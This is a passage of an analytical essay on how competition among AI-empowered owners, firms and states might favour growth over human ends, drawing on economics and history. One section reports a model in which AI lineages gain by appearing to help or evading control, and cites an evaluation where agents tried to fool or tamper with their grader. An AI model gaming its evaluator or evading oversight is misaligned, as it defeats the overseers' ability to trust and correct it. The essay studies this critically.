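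Imitators may also change what they copy. In one of Nettle's simulations, a thousand singers learn songs from the previous generation. Singers of complicated songs have more prestige and attract more pupils, so selection favours complexity. But the pupils forget some of the surprising notes and fill the gaps with obvious ones, and over 20 generations the songs become simpler. Owners who admire a growth maximizer could similarly copy most of his thrift but still buy a holiday house. If each round of imitators spent a little more, reinvestment could fall even though everyone was copying the thriftiest person they knew.

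Firms find it particularly hard to copy one another. Hodgson and Knudsen argue that people have evolved over millions of years to notice which of another person's actions matter, whereas complex organizations are very recent. Firms that successfully copy a routine usually need personal contact and advice as well as written instructions. An instruction to an AI would be much easier to copy, since anyone who obtained the text could give her own AI the same order.

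Investors can spread a strategy even if no firm copies it. Suppose one firm earns 7 per cent because it keeps an old factory open for the sake of the town, and another earns 8 per cent because it doesn't. If investors move their money to the more profitable firm, the first firm shrinks, although no manager has changed anything. Competition for investment could therefore eliminate the human ends that firms pursue at the expense of their returns, though by Fisher's reasoning shareholders could still spend all their dividends on human ends such as opera.

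Hiring could have a similar effect. If a board promotes whoever expands a division fastest, people who enjoy expansion will tend to run the firm, whatever the shareholders want. Managers who change employers also take their habits with them, and Hodgson and Knudsen name the movement of employees as one of the main ways routines spread. An obedient AI manager would have no taste for expansion of its own, so this kind of selection would act mainly on the people who still give the orders in firms, trusts and states.

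Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, studied 36,144 manufacturers in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly between 2000 and 2007. They found that industries' productivity rose more from improvements inside firms than from selection, the shift of business towards better firms. More productive firms grew only slightly faster than the rest, even though productivity differed widely. In Britain, a firm one standard deviation above its industry's average was more than three times as productive as a firm one standard deviation below it.

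This suggests that firms have mostly changed by learning, which would appear in the transmission term. But it is weaker evidence about reinvestment than about productivity. A productive firm can pay out its profits and stay the same size, but if two owners earn the same return, the one who reinvests more must grow faster.

### How long do family fortunes last?

Studies have found that differences in wealth between English families shrink slowly over generations. Clark and Cummins (2015), in *Intergenerational wealth mobility in England, 1858-2012*, traced families through 18,869 people with rare surnames and found that wealth was still correlated across five generations. They estimate the underlying elasticity at 0.70 to 0.75 per generation. At 0.70, the children of a family ten times as rich as another would on average be about five times as rich as the other family's children, and its descendants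 five generations on would be about one and a half times as rich. *Persistence of Wealth Shocks* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.32 across six generations of Englishmen, from those born around 1769 to those born around 1925.

Some traces last even longer. Barone and Mocetti (2020), in *Intergenerational mobility in the very long run*, used surnames to link Florence residents in 1427 with those in 2011. The elasticity of earnings over those six centuries was about 0.04, so a family that earned twice as much as another in 1427 would have descendants who earned about 3 per cent more in 2011. The elasticity was higher for wealth.

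The largest fortunes seem more fragile. According to InvestmentNews' *What history says about the fleeting fortunes of America's wealthiest families* (2025), research covering 1850 to 1940 found that many of the richest Americans lost their wealth and that their descendants rarely returned to the top. *Addendum to Fertility Inheritance and Concentration of Wealth* (2025) presents such losses as normal, because there are many more ways to lose a fortune than to make one.

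On this evidence, families keep some advantage for a long time, but the gaps between them shrink. Persistent differences in reinvestment would make those gaps widen. The studies also measure how long money lasts, which is a poor guide to how long thrift lasts. In *Intergenerational Wealth Mobility and the Role of Inheritance*, Adermon, Lindahl and Waldenström (2018) examined up to four generations of Swedish families. They found that bequests and gifts account for at least half of the resemblance in wealth between parents and children, and earnings and education for only a quarter. That leaves at most about a quarter for everything else, including any habit of saving that children learn at home. In *Long Legacies And Fights In A Competitive Universe*, Hanson cites the pattern of "rags to riches to rags in three generations" as a sign that people who know how to build wealth don't pass the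 habit on to their grandchildren.

### When the instruction never changes

An obedient AI could preserve a founder's habit of reinvesting as well as the money. If a trust's AI follows the founder's order to reinvest everything, a strategy that used to fade within three generations could last as long as the trust. That would increase heritability much more than any improvement in how parents raise their children.

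Suppose growth maximizers reinvest all their income and everyone else reinvests 80 per cent. At a return of 5 per cent, growth maximizers multiply their wealth by 1.05 a year and everyone else by 1.04. Suppose also that some of the growth maximizers' wealth moves to the second group each year, because an owner dies or changes her mind, and none moves back. If about 1 per cent moves each year, the growth maximizers' advantage disappears. A typical growth-maximizing fortune could then last a century before an owner stopped reinvesting everything, and growth maximizers would still never take over.

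At a return of 100 per cent, growth maximizers' wealth would be multiplied by 2 each year and other owners' wealth by 1.8, so 10 per cent of growth maximizers' wealth would have to move to the other group each year to cancel their advantage. If only 5 per cent moved, growth maximizers would settle at half of all wealth. Ordinary human inconstancy may therefore have been enough to hold them back at past returns, but it would have to be about ten times greater to do so in a very fast-growing economy. Obedient AI could nearly eliminate it for any owner who wanted her instruction to last.

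However, an owner who tires of accumulating can still change her order, and heirs she hasn't bound to it can change it the day they inherit. A human steward might have resisted, out of habit or because his salary depended on the size of the fund, but an obedient AI would not. When owners remain free to change their orders, a strategy therefore lasts only as long as they want it to, which may be less time than it lasted when a whole staff had to change course.

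The effect on selection depends on who gives up that freedom. Owners with human ends could also bind their heirs, for example to spend a fifth of income on schools for ever, but this would preserve a strategy that loses share to growth maximizers. If growth maximizers bind their heirs and everyone else stays free, only the free owners can change sides, so every conversion adds to the growth maximizers' share. If growth maximizers stay free as well, owners can convert in either direction, and which direction prevails depends on whether very wealthy people want still more wealth.

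### Selection among the AIs themselves

Most evolutionary arguments about AI treat the machines as the population. In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on people to exist. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks examined how competition among AI developers could favour systems that preserve themselves and gather resources. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) cites both and turns Butler's conjecture into a mathematical model.

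In Lo and Zhao's model, the individual is a fixed amount of computing power, enough to run one copy of an AI. Copies that share a policy form a lineage, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment, lasting from a few months to a year. Each copy either spends part of its resources on a service to humans (aligned action) or puts everything into making more copies (self-directed action). A lineage passes on how often its copies help. Designers determine how faithfully this trait is passed on, whereas biology determines the fidelity of inheritance in animals.

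Helping slows a lineage's growth, and if it only makes humanity richer, competing lineages share the benefit. But all the copies in a lineage can fail together, for example because of a flaw in their shared code. If people prefer to restore copies that helped them, helping insures the lineage against such a failure. Suppose this happens in one cycle out of 50, helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, and restoration is the only reward. If people always restore the right copies and no lineage can restore itself, the fastest-growing lineage helps 20 per cent of the time.

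That result is fragile. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, selection favours giving no help at all if people restore the right copies less than about 86 per cent of the time. Even if people never make a mistake, the same happens once a lineage's ability to restore itself exceeds about a fifth of humans' ability to restore it. Penalties for self-directed action can also backfire if people judge the copies badly, because lineages may gain more by appearing to help or by evading control. Lo and Zhao cite a 2026 OpenAI evaluation in which about 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

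Faithful obedience removes the conflict at the centre of this model, because the owner, rather than the AI, decides how much of the AI's output goes to serving people and how much to copying the AI. The AI has no reason to fool her, and she doesn't have to guess whether it deserves her support. AI designs would still compete, but owners would buy the ones that best carry out their orders, much as farmers keep the breeds of sheep that suit them.

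Even when every AI obeys its owner, helping others still uses resources that the owner could have reinvested. An AI whose owner tells it to reinvest everything is perfectly aligned in the sense of obeying her, yet it does exactly what Lo and Zhao call self-directed action. Another owner, who orders her AI to spend a tenth of its output on public health, takes the same loss as a helpful lineage in their model. She might also receive the same insurance, if the people she helped rescued her after a disaster. But they could rescue her only if they still had something she needed, and full automation would leave people without capital very little to offer.

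## Does a smaller share matter if everyone grows richer?

An owner can grow much richer and still lose nearly all her share of the world's wealth. Suppose two owners start with £1 million each. The first spends more, so her fortune grows a thousandfold, to £1 billion, while the second's grows a millionfold, to £1 trillion. The first owner's share of their combined wealth falls from one half to about 0.1 per cent.

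She could still buy far more of anything that machines can produce in quantity. If prices stayed the same, she could afford a thousand times as much medicine, furniture or tutoring as before, and automation would probably make most of these cheaper. Her rival's trillion would not stop her from buying them, since the factories that supply him can supply her too.

She loses when both of them want something that nobody can make more of. Suppose they want the same stretch of coast, which at the start costs £500,000, half her fortune. If its price rises in line with the richer bidder's wealth, it ends up at £500 billion, which is 500 times everything she owns by then.

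### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch introduced the term "positional goods" in 1976. His son Donald Hirsch quotes his definition in *Note Biografiche*. It covers goods, jobs and social relationships that are scarce, either absolutely or because society makes them so, or that get worse through crowding as more people use them. An empty road is positional, but a car is not, because factories can always build more cars. Fred Hirsch argued in *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that no amount of growth can satisfy everyone's desire for distinction, exclusive access or positions of leadership.

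Later economists used the term "positional good" differently, as *The Nature, History and Significance of the Concept of Positional Goods* (Schneider, 2007) explains. *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (Frank, 2005) calls a good positional if its value to a person depends heavily on what other people have. Most people say they would rather have a house of 3,000 square feet where others have 2,000 than a house of 4,000 where others have 6,000. But most would rather have four weeks of holiday while others get six than two weeks while others get one. Houses are therefore more positional than holidays, and people who compete over houses may buy too much housing and take too little time off.

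Those answers are about imaginary choices, but homeowners seem to react similarly. *The Mcmansion Effect* combines surveys with data on three million suburban American houses. Owners became less satisfied with their own homes when builders put up very large houses in their county, provided the new houses were easy to see from the road. They did not become less satisfied with their neighbourhoods.

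With a smaller share, an owner may therefore be unable to get something scarce, or she may keep what she has and enjoy it less. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch never shows why this is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life that people should learn to accept. The objection is persuasive for Hirsch's example of holiday homes in the Hamptons, but less so for Frank's example of parents who must keep up with local spending on housing or send their children to worse schools.

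### What would stay scarce after automation?

Ordinary land should remain affordable for a long time. Trammell and Patel point out that the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect quadrillionaires to bid up the price of the world's most beautiful beach but to take no interest in the million or so family homes around Kansas City.

They also note that owners of natural resources receive only about 5 per cent of the world's income. That share could stay low for many years, but would presumably approach 100 per cent if solar panels and robot factories filled the planet. A smaller share would then generally mean having less in absolute terms. If nobody could produce more energy or food without more land, an owner whose share of the land fell from one half to 0.1 per cent would have a five-hundredth as much of both.

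She could avoid this by buying scarce things early and refusing to sell. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten expects land on Earth and authentic old artefacts to soar in value if humanity spreads through the universe. An owner who already has a beach can keep it however rich her neighbours become, as long as the law protects her title and she can pay any property tax.

Space is also limited, but on a different scale. Alexander compares the world's 3,000 billionaires with the galaxy's 400 billion stars, which is more than 130 million stars each. An owner with 0.1 per cent of the galaxy would have 400 million stars. That is more than she could need for her family or town, but not enough if she wanted to fill the galaxy with happy people.

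Status is harder to supply. Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, responds to Trammell and Patel in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He argues that if AI can do every job, everyone can have food, clothing and any service they can imagine, so it may not matter who owns the robots. But he also thinks people judge their lives by comparison. As a boy in small-town Wisconsin, he gained some status from a single flight because many of his friends had never flown. Now anyone can open Instagram and see strangers on private jets.

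Frank reports that people care most about their rank among those near them. A human-centred owner might therefore mind a nearby trillionaire more than one in another galaxy, and Thompson considers this a reason to explore space.

Thompson is optimistic mainly because he expects people to keep wanting other people, as lovers, artists and podcast hosts. Farming employed 81 per cent of Americans in 1810 and about 1 per cent two centuries later, and people found kinds of work nobody had foreseen. If he is right, people without capital could still earn a living from work that customers want a human to do. But this demand helps those who sell human company more than those who want to buy it. If the number of musicians barely grows, the richest listeners can outbid everyone else for them.

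### Paying for influence

Rivals can also spend money to take political influence or security from one another. Economists describe such struggles with a contest function. If owner i spends xᵢ, her influence is

pᵢ = xᵢᵐ / Σ xⱼᵐ,

where Σ means the sum over all contestants. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, explains that pᵢ can be either her chance of winning the whole prize or the share of it that she gets. The power m measures how strongly the result depends on spending. According to Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, the contest is close to a lottery when m is near zero, while the biggest spender is certain to win as m becomes infinitely large.

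Suppose both owners spend 1 per cent of their wealth on influence, so she spends £10 million and he spends £10 billion. If m is 1, she gets 0.1 per cent of the influence, the same as her share of their wealth. The table shows the results for a lower and a higher value of m, and for the case where he faces a thousand owners like her.

| Influence against the richer owner | m = ½ | m = 2 |
|---|---|---|
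| One smaller owner | 3.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 smaller owners acting separately | 97% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 smaller owners pooling their money | 50% | 50% |

When m is below 1, many small owners together have more influence than one large owner who spends the same total. The large owner could respond by dividing his money among a thousand front organizations, which would bring the small owners' share of influence back down to half. When m is above 1, small owners have almost no influence unless they pool their money.

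She can't solve the problem by caring more about politics than he does. If he spent a thousandth of his wealth on influence, she would have to spend all of hers to match him.

Under this formula, a contestant who spends nothing gets nothing as long as anyone else spends something. Hirshleifer proposes an alternative in which the result depends on the difference between the two amounts instead of their ratio. He thinks it suits conflicts in which the weaker side has places of refuge and the winner is tired, distracted or poorly informed. In one of his examples, one contestant values the prize at 400 and spends about 66. The other values it at 100 and does best to spend nothing, but still keeps 6.7 per cent of the prize.

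This is better news for an owner who can't keep up, but it may not last, because the gap between what two owners can afford to spend grows as their fortunes grow. If her rival doubled his spending in that example, she would keep only about 0.5 per cent.

### Does money buy political outcomes?

Nobody has established which exponent fits politics. Jia and colleagues find that few studies estimate contest functions from real data. Researchers can rarely observe effort directly, and contestants adjust their effort as they learn how they are doing. In an election, a candidate who looks likely to win may attract more donations, so winners could outspend losers even if the money had no effect.

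In 1994 the economist Steven Levitt tried to get around this by studying US House elections in which the same two candidates faced each other more than once. He found that campaign spending had an extremely small effect on the result. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman drew on 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero.

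Money seems to buy access. In an earlier experiment by Kalla and Broockman, a political group asked congressional offices to meet some of its members, all of whom had donated to campaigns. Senior officials made themselves available three to four times as often when the group revealed that its members were donors. More meetings give donors more chances to influence the details of a law, though a meeting doesn't guarantee a vote.

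These findings count against a high power in ordinary American elections, where both sides usually have enough money to make themselves heard. They are much weaker evidence about an owner who could outspend everyone else a thousandfold. Such an owner also has other options. The investor Paul Graham, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, worries that the rich will tilt elections, pay bribes for pardons or buy up the news media. Graham used to say that technology billionaires didn't do this. He now says that some do, though he still thinks it is rare.

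### Is a small fortune safe?

Zvi sees little wrong with inequality in itself. He would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth, and an end to ageing for himself and his loved ones, even if other people owned galaxies. He cites a review in *Nature* that concluded that economic inequality does not amount to poor well-being or mental health. Patel disagrees and, on Zvi's reading, would find it hard to justify Larry Page's heirs owning galaxies even if everyone else could have $10 million a year.

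The case for not worrying is strongest if small fortunes are secure, and there is some reason to think they would be. The trillionaire in the example would gain very little by robbing the billionaire, because he earns as much as her fortune in about a week at a return of 5 per cent, and in less than nine hours at 100 per cent.

But robbing her might also be easy for him, and he may want her beach more than her money. A thousand owners like her would together have as much as he does, so robbing them all would tempt him much more. One reader of Zvi's essay argues that studies of well-being measure the wrong outcome, and that the important question is whether a very unequal society stays stable enough to protect property at all. Another reader repeats Zvi's cheerful acceptance of the galaxy owners and attributes it to a "Man About To Be Killed By His Galactic Neighbors".

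Zvi himself accepts that enough wealth soon becomes power. Thompson doubts that today's property law would survive, and expects people to understand property very differently as abundance spreads. He offers this as a reason not to worry about inequality. But depending on who writes them, new property laws could take land from small owners as easily as they could break up large fortunes.

Trammell and Patel suggest that ordinary people could keep some power even if nobody needed their work, because they could still do damage. With some imagination, a society might keep this power spread widely enough to give everyone a say in its laws. They compare this to people going to the gym for the exercise they once got at work.

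Kulveit replies in a comment on their essay that biological weapons mostly endanger humans, so they would be a weak threat against a state that ran on machines. He adds that if the threat did work, the state would have a reason to keep fewer people, or to keep them where they could do no harm. If every AI is obedient, the people giving the orders would still be vulnerable to these weapons, which weakens his first point but strengthens his second, since they would have even more reason to disarm everyone else.

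An owner's safety therefore depends on her relative wealth unless something besides her own spending protects her. Defence might be much cheaper than attack, or large owners might be unable to change the law without the consent of small ones. If neither is true, richer rivals could take her billion or reduce its value.

### Aims that money can satisfy

How much an owner loses also depends on whether her aims have a limit. Suppose she wants to pay for the schooling of 1,000 children at £10,000 a year each, and her money earns 5 per cent. Her original £1 million would have paid for five of them. With £1 billion, she can pay for all 1,000 permanently and have £800 million left, even though her rival has £1 trillion.

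Now suppose she wants there to be as many happy lives as possible. She can support a thousand times as many as when she started, but her share of the resources that could support them has fallen from half to 0.1 per cent. Most of the lives she hoped for will never exist unless her rival wants them too.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) considers whether great wealth would make people more altruistic. Once their own needs were met, people with even a weak wish to do good might spend most of their wealth on it. But some selfish wants, such as a wish to own more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival, could never be satisfied.

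Forethought puts billionaires' total wealth at about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5 per cent return. Billionaires now give away about $50 billion a year, or 6 per cent of that income. Forethought treats this as weak evidence that people would not give away a much larger fraction if they became much richer.

### How trade can protect a small share

An owner with a small share may still get nearly everything she wants if nobody else wants it much. Forethought imagines a multimillionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait on it. He has a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because most of their owners would rather have his money.

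The same could happen with the Earth. Suppose her rival only wants as much energy as possible, from any source. The Earth receives less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light. She could offer him 0.1 per cent of the Sun's output, about two million times as much light as falls on the Earth, in return for leaving the planet alone, and both would gain.

Owners can also trade because they differ in patience or in their attitude to risk. An owner who wants to help people alive today could give up resources in the distant future for more resources now. Sometimes two owners can use the same resources. In one of Forethought's examples, one side cares only about happiness and the other mainly about wisdom, so they agree to create a society of people who are both happy and wise. Forethought expects advanced AI to make such deals easier to find and contracts easier to enforce.

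Trade helps much less when both sides want as much as possible of the same thing. If two owners want to fill the universe with worship of different gods, neither has much to offer the other. Each could more easily make a deal with someone who cares mostly about nature.

Forethought notes that any bargain depends on how much power each side has and on what would happen without an agreement. An owner who expects her share to fall from one half to 0.1 per cent should therefore try to settle terms while she still has half. Her rival can expect better terms later, so he has reason to wait. She may have to offer him more than he could gain by waiting, or find others who will join her in refusing to trade with him.

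Another reason to bargain early is that people who are not yet very rich may be satisfied with a guarantee of the things they need most. Once they have those things, Forethought argues, they may want ever more of something else, which would make them much harder to satisfy.

### How threats can undo trade

Owners can also use differences between their aims in the opposite way, by making threats. In Forethought's example, Bob cares a great deal about the mistreatment of animals and Alice does not. Alice can threaten to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. Whether or not he agrees, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if Alice had never been involved.

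Such a threat can be very profitable. If Alice can open a cruel farm for £1 million and Bob would pay £100 million to prevent it, she can demand almost £100 million from him. Bob would struggle to threaten a growth maximizer in return, because such a rival cares only about growth and he is too poor to reduce it.

An owner facing such a threat could refuse to give in, but her rival might then carry it out to make his future threats believable. Forethought warns that even a small amount of this could destroy most of the value of the future if terrible things count for more than good things, or take fewer resources to produce. An owner with modest aims isn't safe either. Her rivals could leave her the Earth and give up almost nothing, but they could also threaten to ruin it.

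Forethought recommends trying hard to prevent such threats, even if that means giving up a lot, but is not sure that every side would accept a legal system that reliably prevented them. An owner who expects to profit from threats has a reason to reject such a system, and the larger his share becomes, the harder it is for everyone else to impose it on him.

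## Does military rivalry select among states?

An owner who falls behind in a market keeps what she has, as long as a state protects it. A state has no such protector, so a stronger neighbour can take its land, its revenue or its independence. If spending on citizens slows a state's growth relative to states that don't spend on theirs, war could eliminate that state, while slower growth alone would only reduce its share.

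The best-known account of this kind of selection comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who wrote that "war made the state, and the state made war". Rulers in early modern Europe needed armies to survive, and paying for them required tax collectors, records and officials. Medieval kings had left much of this work to local lords. Rulers who took it over could pay for larger armies, conquer more land and tax that land too, while those who didn't lost territory and sometimes their whole state. Political scientists call this the bellicist theory of the state.

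Prussia fits the theory well. It conquered Silesia from Austria in 1740 and then more than doubled the taxes it collected there, as Gennaioli and Voth report in *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (2015). It did so by employing salaried officials and suppressing the assembly that represented local interests.

### How many states did Europe lose?

According to *War Did Make States* (Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues, 2023), Tilly estimated that Europe had about 200 states in 1500 and as few as 25 in 1918. But First Things' *State-formation* attributes an estimate of 500 states in 1500 to his 1975 book. The totals depend heavily on which small principalities count as states. Data from the political scientist Scott Abramson show the number falling only from 263 in 1490 to 215 in 1790, which would put most of the decline after the French Revolution.

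Cederman and colleagues calculate the chance that two random points in Europe lie in the same state, a measure that keeps tiny states from dominating the result. This chance rose from 9 per cent in 1490 to 23 per cent in 1790 and stayed above 30 per cent throughout the nineteenth century. They also matched border changes to 346 wars. Large states gained more land than small ones, especially in wartime, and states that had already won land through war tended to win more.

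States also grew without war. France gained somewhat more land peacefully than through war from 1490 to 1790, and the Habsburgs acquired much of their early empire by marriage. Small states were more likely than large ones to disappear in wartime, but less likely in peacetime.

### When does money win wars?

Gennaioli and Voth ask why frequent wars built strong states in Europe after 1500 but not in medieval Europe or pre-colonial Bali. In their model, two rulers collect revenues R₁ and R₂, and the winner of a war takes both. Let p be the first ruler's chance of winning and σ the fraction of revenue that survives the fighting. The first ruler gains by attacking if

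p × σ × (R₁ + R₂) > R₁.

Suppose one ruler collects 60, the other collects 40, and a war would destroy a tenth of the total and leave the rest to the winner. If money makes no difference to who wins, each ruler has an even chance and can expect 45 from a war. The poorer ruler gains by attacking, and neither has much reason to raise revenue that an enemy may take. If money gives the richer ruler an 80 per cent chance of winning, he can expect 72 and the poorer one only 18, so the richer ruler attacks. A ruler whose country is hard to unite may then give up trying to compete, because his chance of winning no longer justifies the effort.

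Gennaioli and Voth studied 374 European battles between 1500 and 1800. The richer side won less than half the time before 1650, but afterwards it won more often than it lost. Over the whole period, increasing the richer side's revenue advantage by one standard deviation raised its chance of victory from 54.5 to 62.8 per cent. They attribute the growing importance of money to cannon, expensive fortresses and standing armies. However, their regression for the years before 1650 uses only 38 battles, so it is weak evidence that the effect of money increased.

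States also diverged as the model predicts. In England, tax per person rose from 1.5 days of an urban worker's wages in 1500 to 15.5 days by the 1780s. In the Ottoman Empire it fell slightly. Poland's revenue dropped from half of England's to a twentieth, and its neighbours divided the country among themselves.

On this evidence, war favoured states that could raise money and turn it into military force. It didn't necessarily favour states that neglected their people, since a ruler who depends on taxes has reason to want prosperous taxpayers.

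### Small states and imitators

Abramson is the main critic of the claim that war favoured large states. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2016), he finds that the median European state shrank from about 15,000 square kilometres in 1100 to about 300 in 1790. Average size rose in the later centuries only because a few states became enormous. Small states were also more likely to survive. Rich towns could buy cannon and hire mercenaries, and fifteenth-century Venice collected 60 per cent more revenue than France. Abramson concludes that trade and the growth of towns explain the map of Europe better than war does.

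Cederman and colleagues reply that many large states disappeared for reasons unrelated to war, such as dynastic unions, and that Abramson never linked changes in size to particular conflicts. I find their evidence on which states gained land in wars convincing. But Abramson's finding still matters for owners of AI because it shows that a small, rich state can last for centuries if it can buy the means to defend itself.

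Some states changed without being conquered. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional Selection in International Relations*, asks why territorial states displaced leagues of trading cities such as the Hansa, which at first did very well. When the Hansa went to war with Denmark in 1360, it couldn't make all its members fight. A king could more easily stop his subjects from leaving the costs to others, and foreign powers could expect him to keep an agreement he made on his subjects' behalf. He could also standardize coins, weights and measures, which helped trade and so raised money for war. Some members of rival systems defected to territorial states, and others copied them.

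The political scientist Kenneth Waltz also emphasized imitation. In his theory, a state facing a stronger rival can arm, find allies or adopt the rival's methods. Peter the Great, for example, westernized Russia's army during his wars with Sweden. If states that neglected their citizens seemed to win wars, other governments might copy them and cut spending on their own citizens before anyone had attacked them. Military rivalry could then spread the practice even if no state ceased to exist.

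Outside Europe, rivalry hasn't always produced strong states. China's warring states ended in a single empire, but Cederman and colleagues cite research that attributes state formation elsewhere in East Asia largely to learning and imitation. *Military Rivalries, Alliances and Taxation* reviews explanations for why rivalry failed to build strong states in Latin America and sub-Saharan Africa. Rivalry may build strong states only where a state can already govern effectively, where losing land would be worse than fighting for it, or where people are united enough to pool their resources.

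### Why do states rarely die now?

Violent state death has become rare since 1945. Fazal, in *State Death*, credits a norm against conquest that the United States has promoted and enforced. *What's the difference?* (2022) quotes her finding that voluntary unions, such as Germany's, and voluntary break-ups, such as Czechoslovakia's, have far outnumbered violent deaths. North Vietnam's conquest of the South in 1975 is an exception. Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, but a US-led coalition restored its independence the following year.

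Europe has also become more fragmented. Cederman and colleagues measure this by the chance that two random points lie in the same state. That chance fell to 17 per cent after the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia broke up, about the same as in the early seventeenth century. They suggest that nationalism has contributed, because empires struggle to govern people who want their own state. Russia's difficulty in taking territory from Ukraine after its 2022 invasion illustrates the problem.

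A state can therefore be weak today without losing its independence, which gives it room to spend on its people. But this protection is incomplete. In *The Ripple Effects of the Illegitimacy of War*, O'Mahoney (2024) notes that wars still occur, increasingly as sudden seizures whose results other states often refuse to recognize. Fazal finds that states lying between two rivals are the most vulnerable, and warns that the norm depends on American power and preferences. The norm also does little to restrain the United States.

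### Did the Soviet Union invest too much?

The Soviet Union came closer than most states to being a growth maximizer. It held down consumption for decades to build factories and weapons. By the 1980s it invested roughly 30 per cent of its output and, by American intelligence estimates, spent about 15 per cent on its military, while the United States spent about 6 per cent of a much larger economy. The Soviet Union nevertheless fell behind, and it broke up in 1991 without being invaded.

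In 1995 the economists William Easterly and Stanley Fischer concluded that Soviet growth between 1960 and 1989 was the worst in the world after allowing for investment and education. They argued that this was mainly because the country couldn't easily substitute capital for labour, so each additional machine contributed less. Military spending seems to have made only a modest difference.

This is strong evidence that high investment doesn't guarantee victory for a state whose economy needs workers. It is much weaker evidence about a fully automated economy, which would not have that problem. Bad planning would still waste capital, though good AI advice might reduce the waste.

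The Soviet Union also depended on people to enforce orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow. Troops and special forces didn't carry out the order to storm the parliament building where the hardliners' opponents had gathered, whereas obedient machines would have done so.

### Soldiers, voters and taxes on the rich

When wars required millions of soldiers, governments had another reason to look after their citizens. Reformers could also argue that people who fought for the state deserved a say in running it. Swedish campaigners demanded "one man, one gun, one vote". In 1918 Britain gave the vote to almost all adult men and to many women, and let men who had served in the war vote from the age of 19.

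In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), a study of taxation in 20 countries over two centuries, the political scientists Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries that raised mass armies for the First World War increased taxes on the highest incomes far more than countries that didn't. In the United States, the top rate rose from 7 per cent in 1913 to 77 per cent in 1918. Scheve and Stasavage attribute this to the argument that if the state conscripted poor men while rich men stayed at home and profited from the war, it was only fair that the rich should pay for it. Extending the vote by itself had much less effect on these taxes.

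Mass armies and rights have not always gone together. New Zealand gave women the vote in 1893 without a mass war, while Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union conscripted millions of people who had no free vote. Many European countries have ended conscription since the Cold War and kept generous welfare states, but they still need workers and taxpayers, and their citizens can still vote.

A state with an obedient AI army and a fully automated economy would not need human soldiers or workers. Citizens could no longer bargain by refusing to enlist, striking or withholding taxes on their wages. They might keep their vote, but the government could cancel an election without worrying that its army would disobey.

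### How could neglect become military strength?

Suppose three states start with equal output, and each could grow by 50 per cent a year if it reinvested everything. All three spend 10 per cent of their output on weapons. The frugal state spends another 10 per cent on its citizens, and the sharing state spends 40 per cent. The third state guarantees its citizens a fixed sum equal to 40 per cent of its starting output. All three reinvest the rest.

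| State | Spending on citizens | Output after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Frugal | 10% of output | 29 times the start |
| Sharing | 40% of output | 9 times the start |
| Guaranteeing | A fixed sum | 23 times the start |

After ten years, the frugal state can spend about three times as much on weapons as the sharing state. The contest formula already applied to political influence gives the frugal state a 76 per cent chance of winning a war if the power m is 1 and a 91 per cent chance if it is 2. The sharing state could match its rival's military budget by spending 31 per cent of its output on weapons, but it would then have less to invest and would fall behind even faster.

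The guaranteeing state does much better, as the fixed-sum spender did. Its output falls to about three-quarters of the frugal state's in the fifth and sixth years, then recovers and overtakes the frugal state's in the seventeenth. Military rivalry would therefore put little lasting pressure on a state that guaranteed everyone a good life at a fixed cost, but a state that gave citizens a constant share of its wealth would be in much more danger.

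All this depends on fast growth. If an economy could grow by at most 5 per cent a year, the frugal state would be only about 16 per cent larger than the sharing state after ten years. Alliances, luck or better generals could easily outweigh that.

A growing gap can also cause a war before the stronger side is ready for one. A state that expects to be defenceless in ten years may prefer to fight now, while it still has a chance. The frugal state could promise never to use its advantage, but the sharing state would need a reason to believe the promise.

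### Deterrence, defence and alliances

Nuclear weapons weaken the link between wealth and victory. A state with a tenth of its rival's output can still deter an invasion if enough of its missiles would survive a first strike and reach the rival's cities. The richer state could build ten times as many weapons and still be deterred from using them. Obedient AIs don't remove this restraint, because the people who give them orders could still be killed in retaliation.

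Deterrence might fail if the richer state could find every submarine and shoot down every missile. AI could help with both, and a far larger economy could pay for far more sensors and interceptors. Deterrence also protects governments more reliably than citizens. North Korea's nuclear weapons make an invasion less likely, but they give its rulers no reason to feed their people better.

Defence can be easier than attack in other ways. Cederman and colleagues find that states gained less land where the terrain was rough. But a technology that favours defence protects a poor state only if the state can afford it. In the sixteenth century, low earthen walls faced with brick could withstand cannon fire, and wars became long series of sieges. The walls were so expensive that money became more important in war.

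Weaker states can combine against a stronger one, and European states often did. If the sharing state found two equally rich allies that spent the same fraction on weapons, together they could roughly match the frugal state's military budget after ten years. If the gap kept growing, they would need more allies each year. Each ally would also be tempted to let the others pay, as the Hansa's members were. Treaty bots might help allies enforce their promises, but only if the allies trusted the bots.

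The number of leading states also matters. When hundreds of states compete, luck tends to average out, and selection can favour a trait even if many states that have it fail. With only two or three leading states, one leader's mistake could decide the outcome, whatever each state spends on its citizens. Two or three states can also reach an agreement more easily than two hundred, but if one wins outright, there may be nobody left to restrain it.

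### Could one country outgrow the rest?

A country might become dominant without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines this possibility and sets aside whether other countries would intervene by force. At present, a country that is eight times as large as another stays eight times as large if both grow at the same rate. But if AI could turn output into more labour, and more labour into more output, growth might speed up as an economy got larger. Forethought illustrates this with the equation

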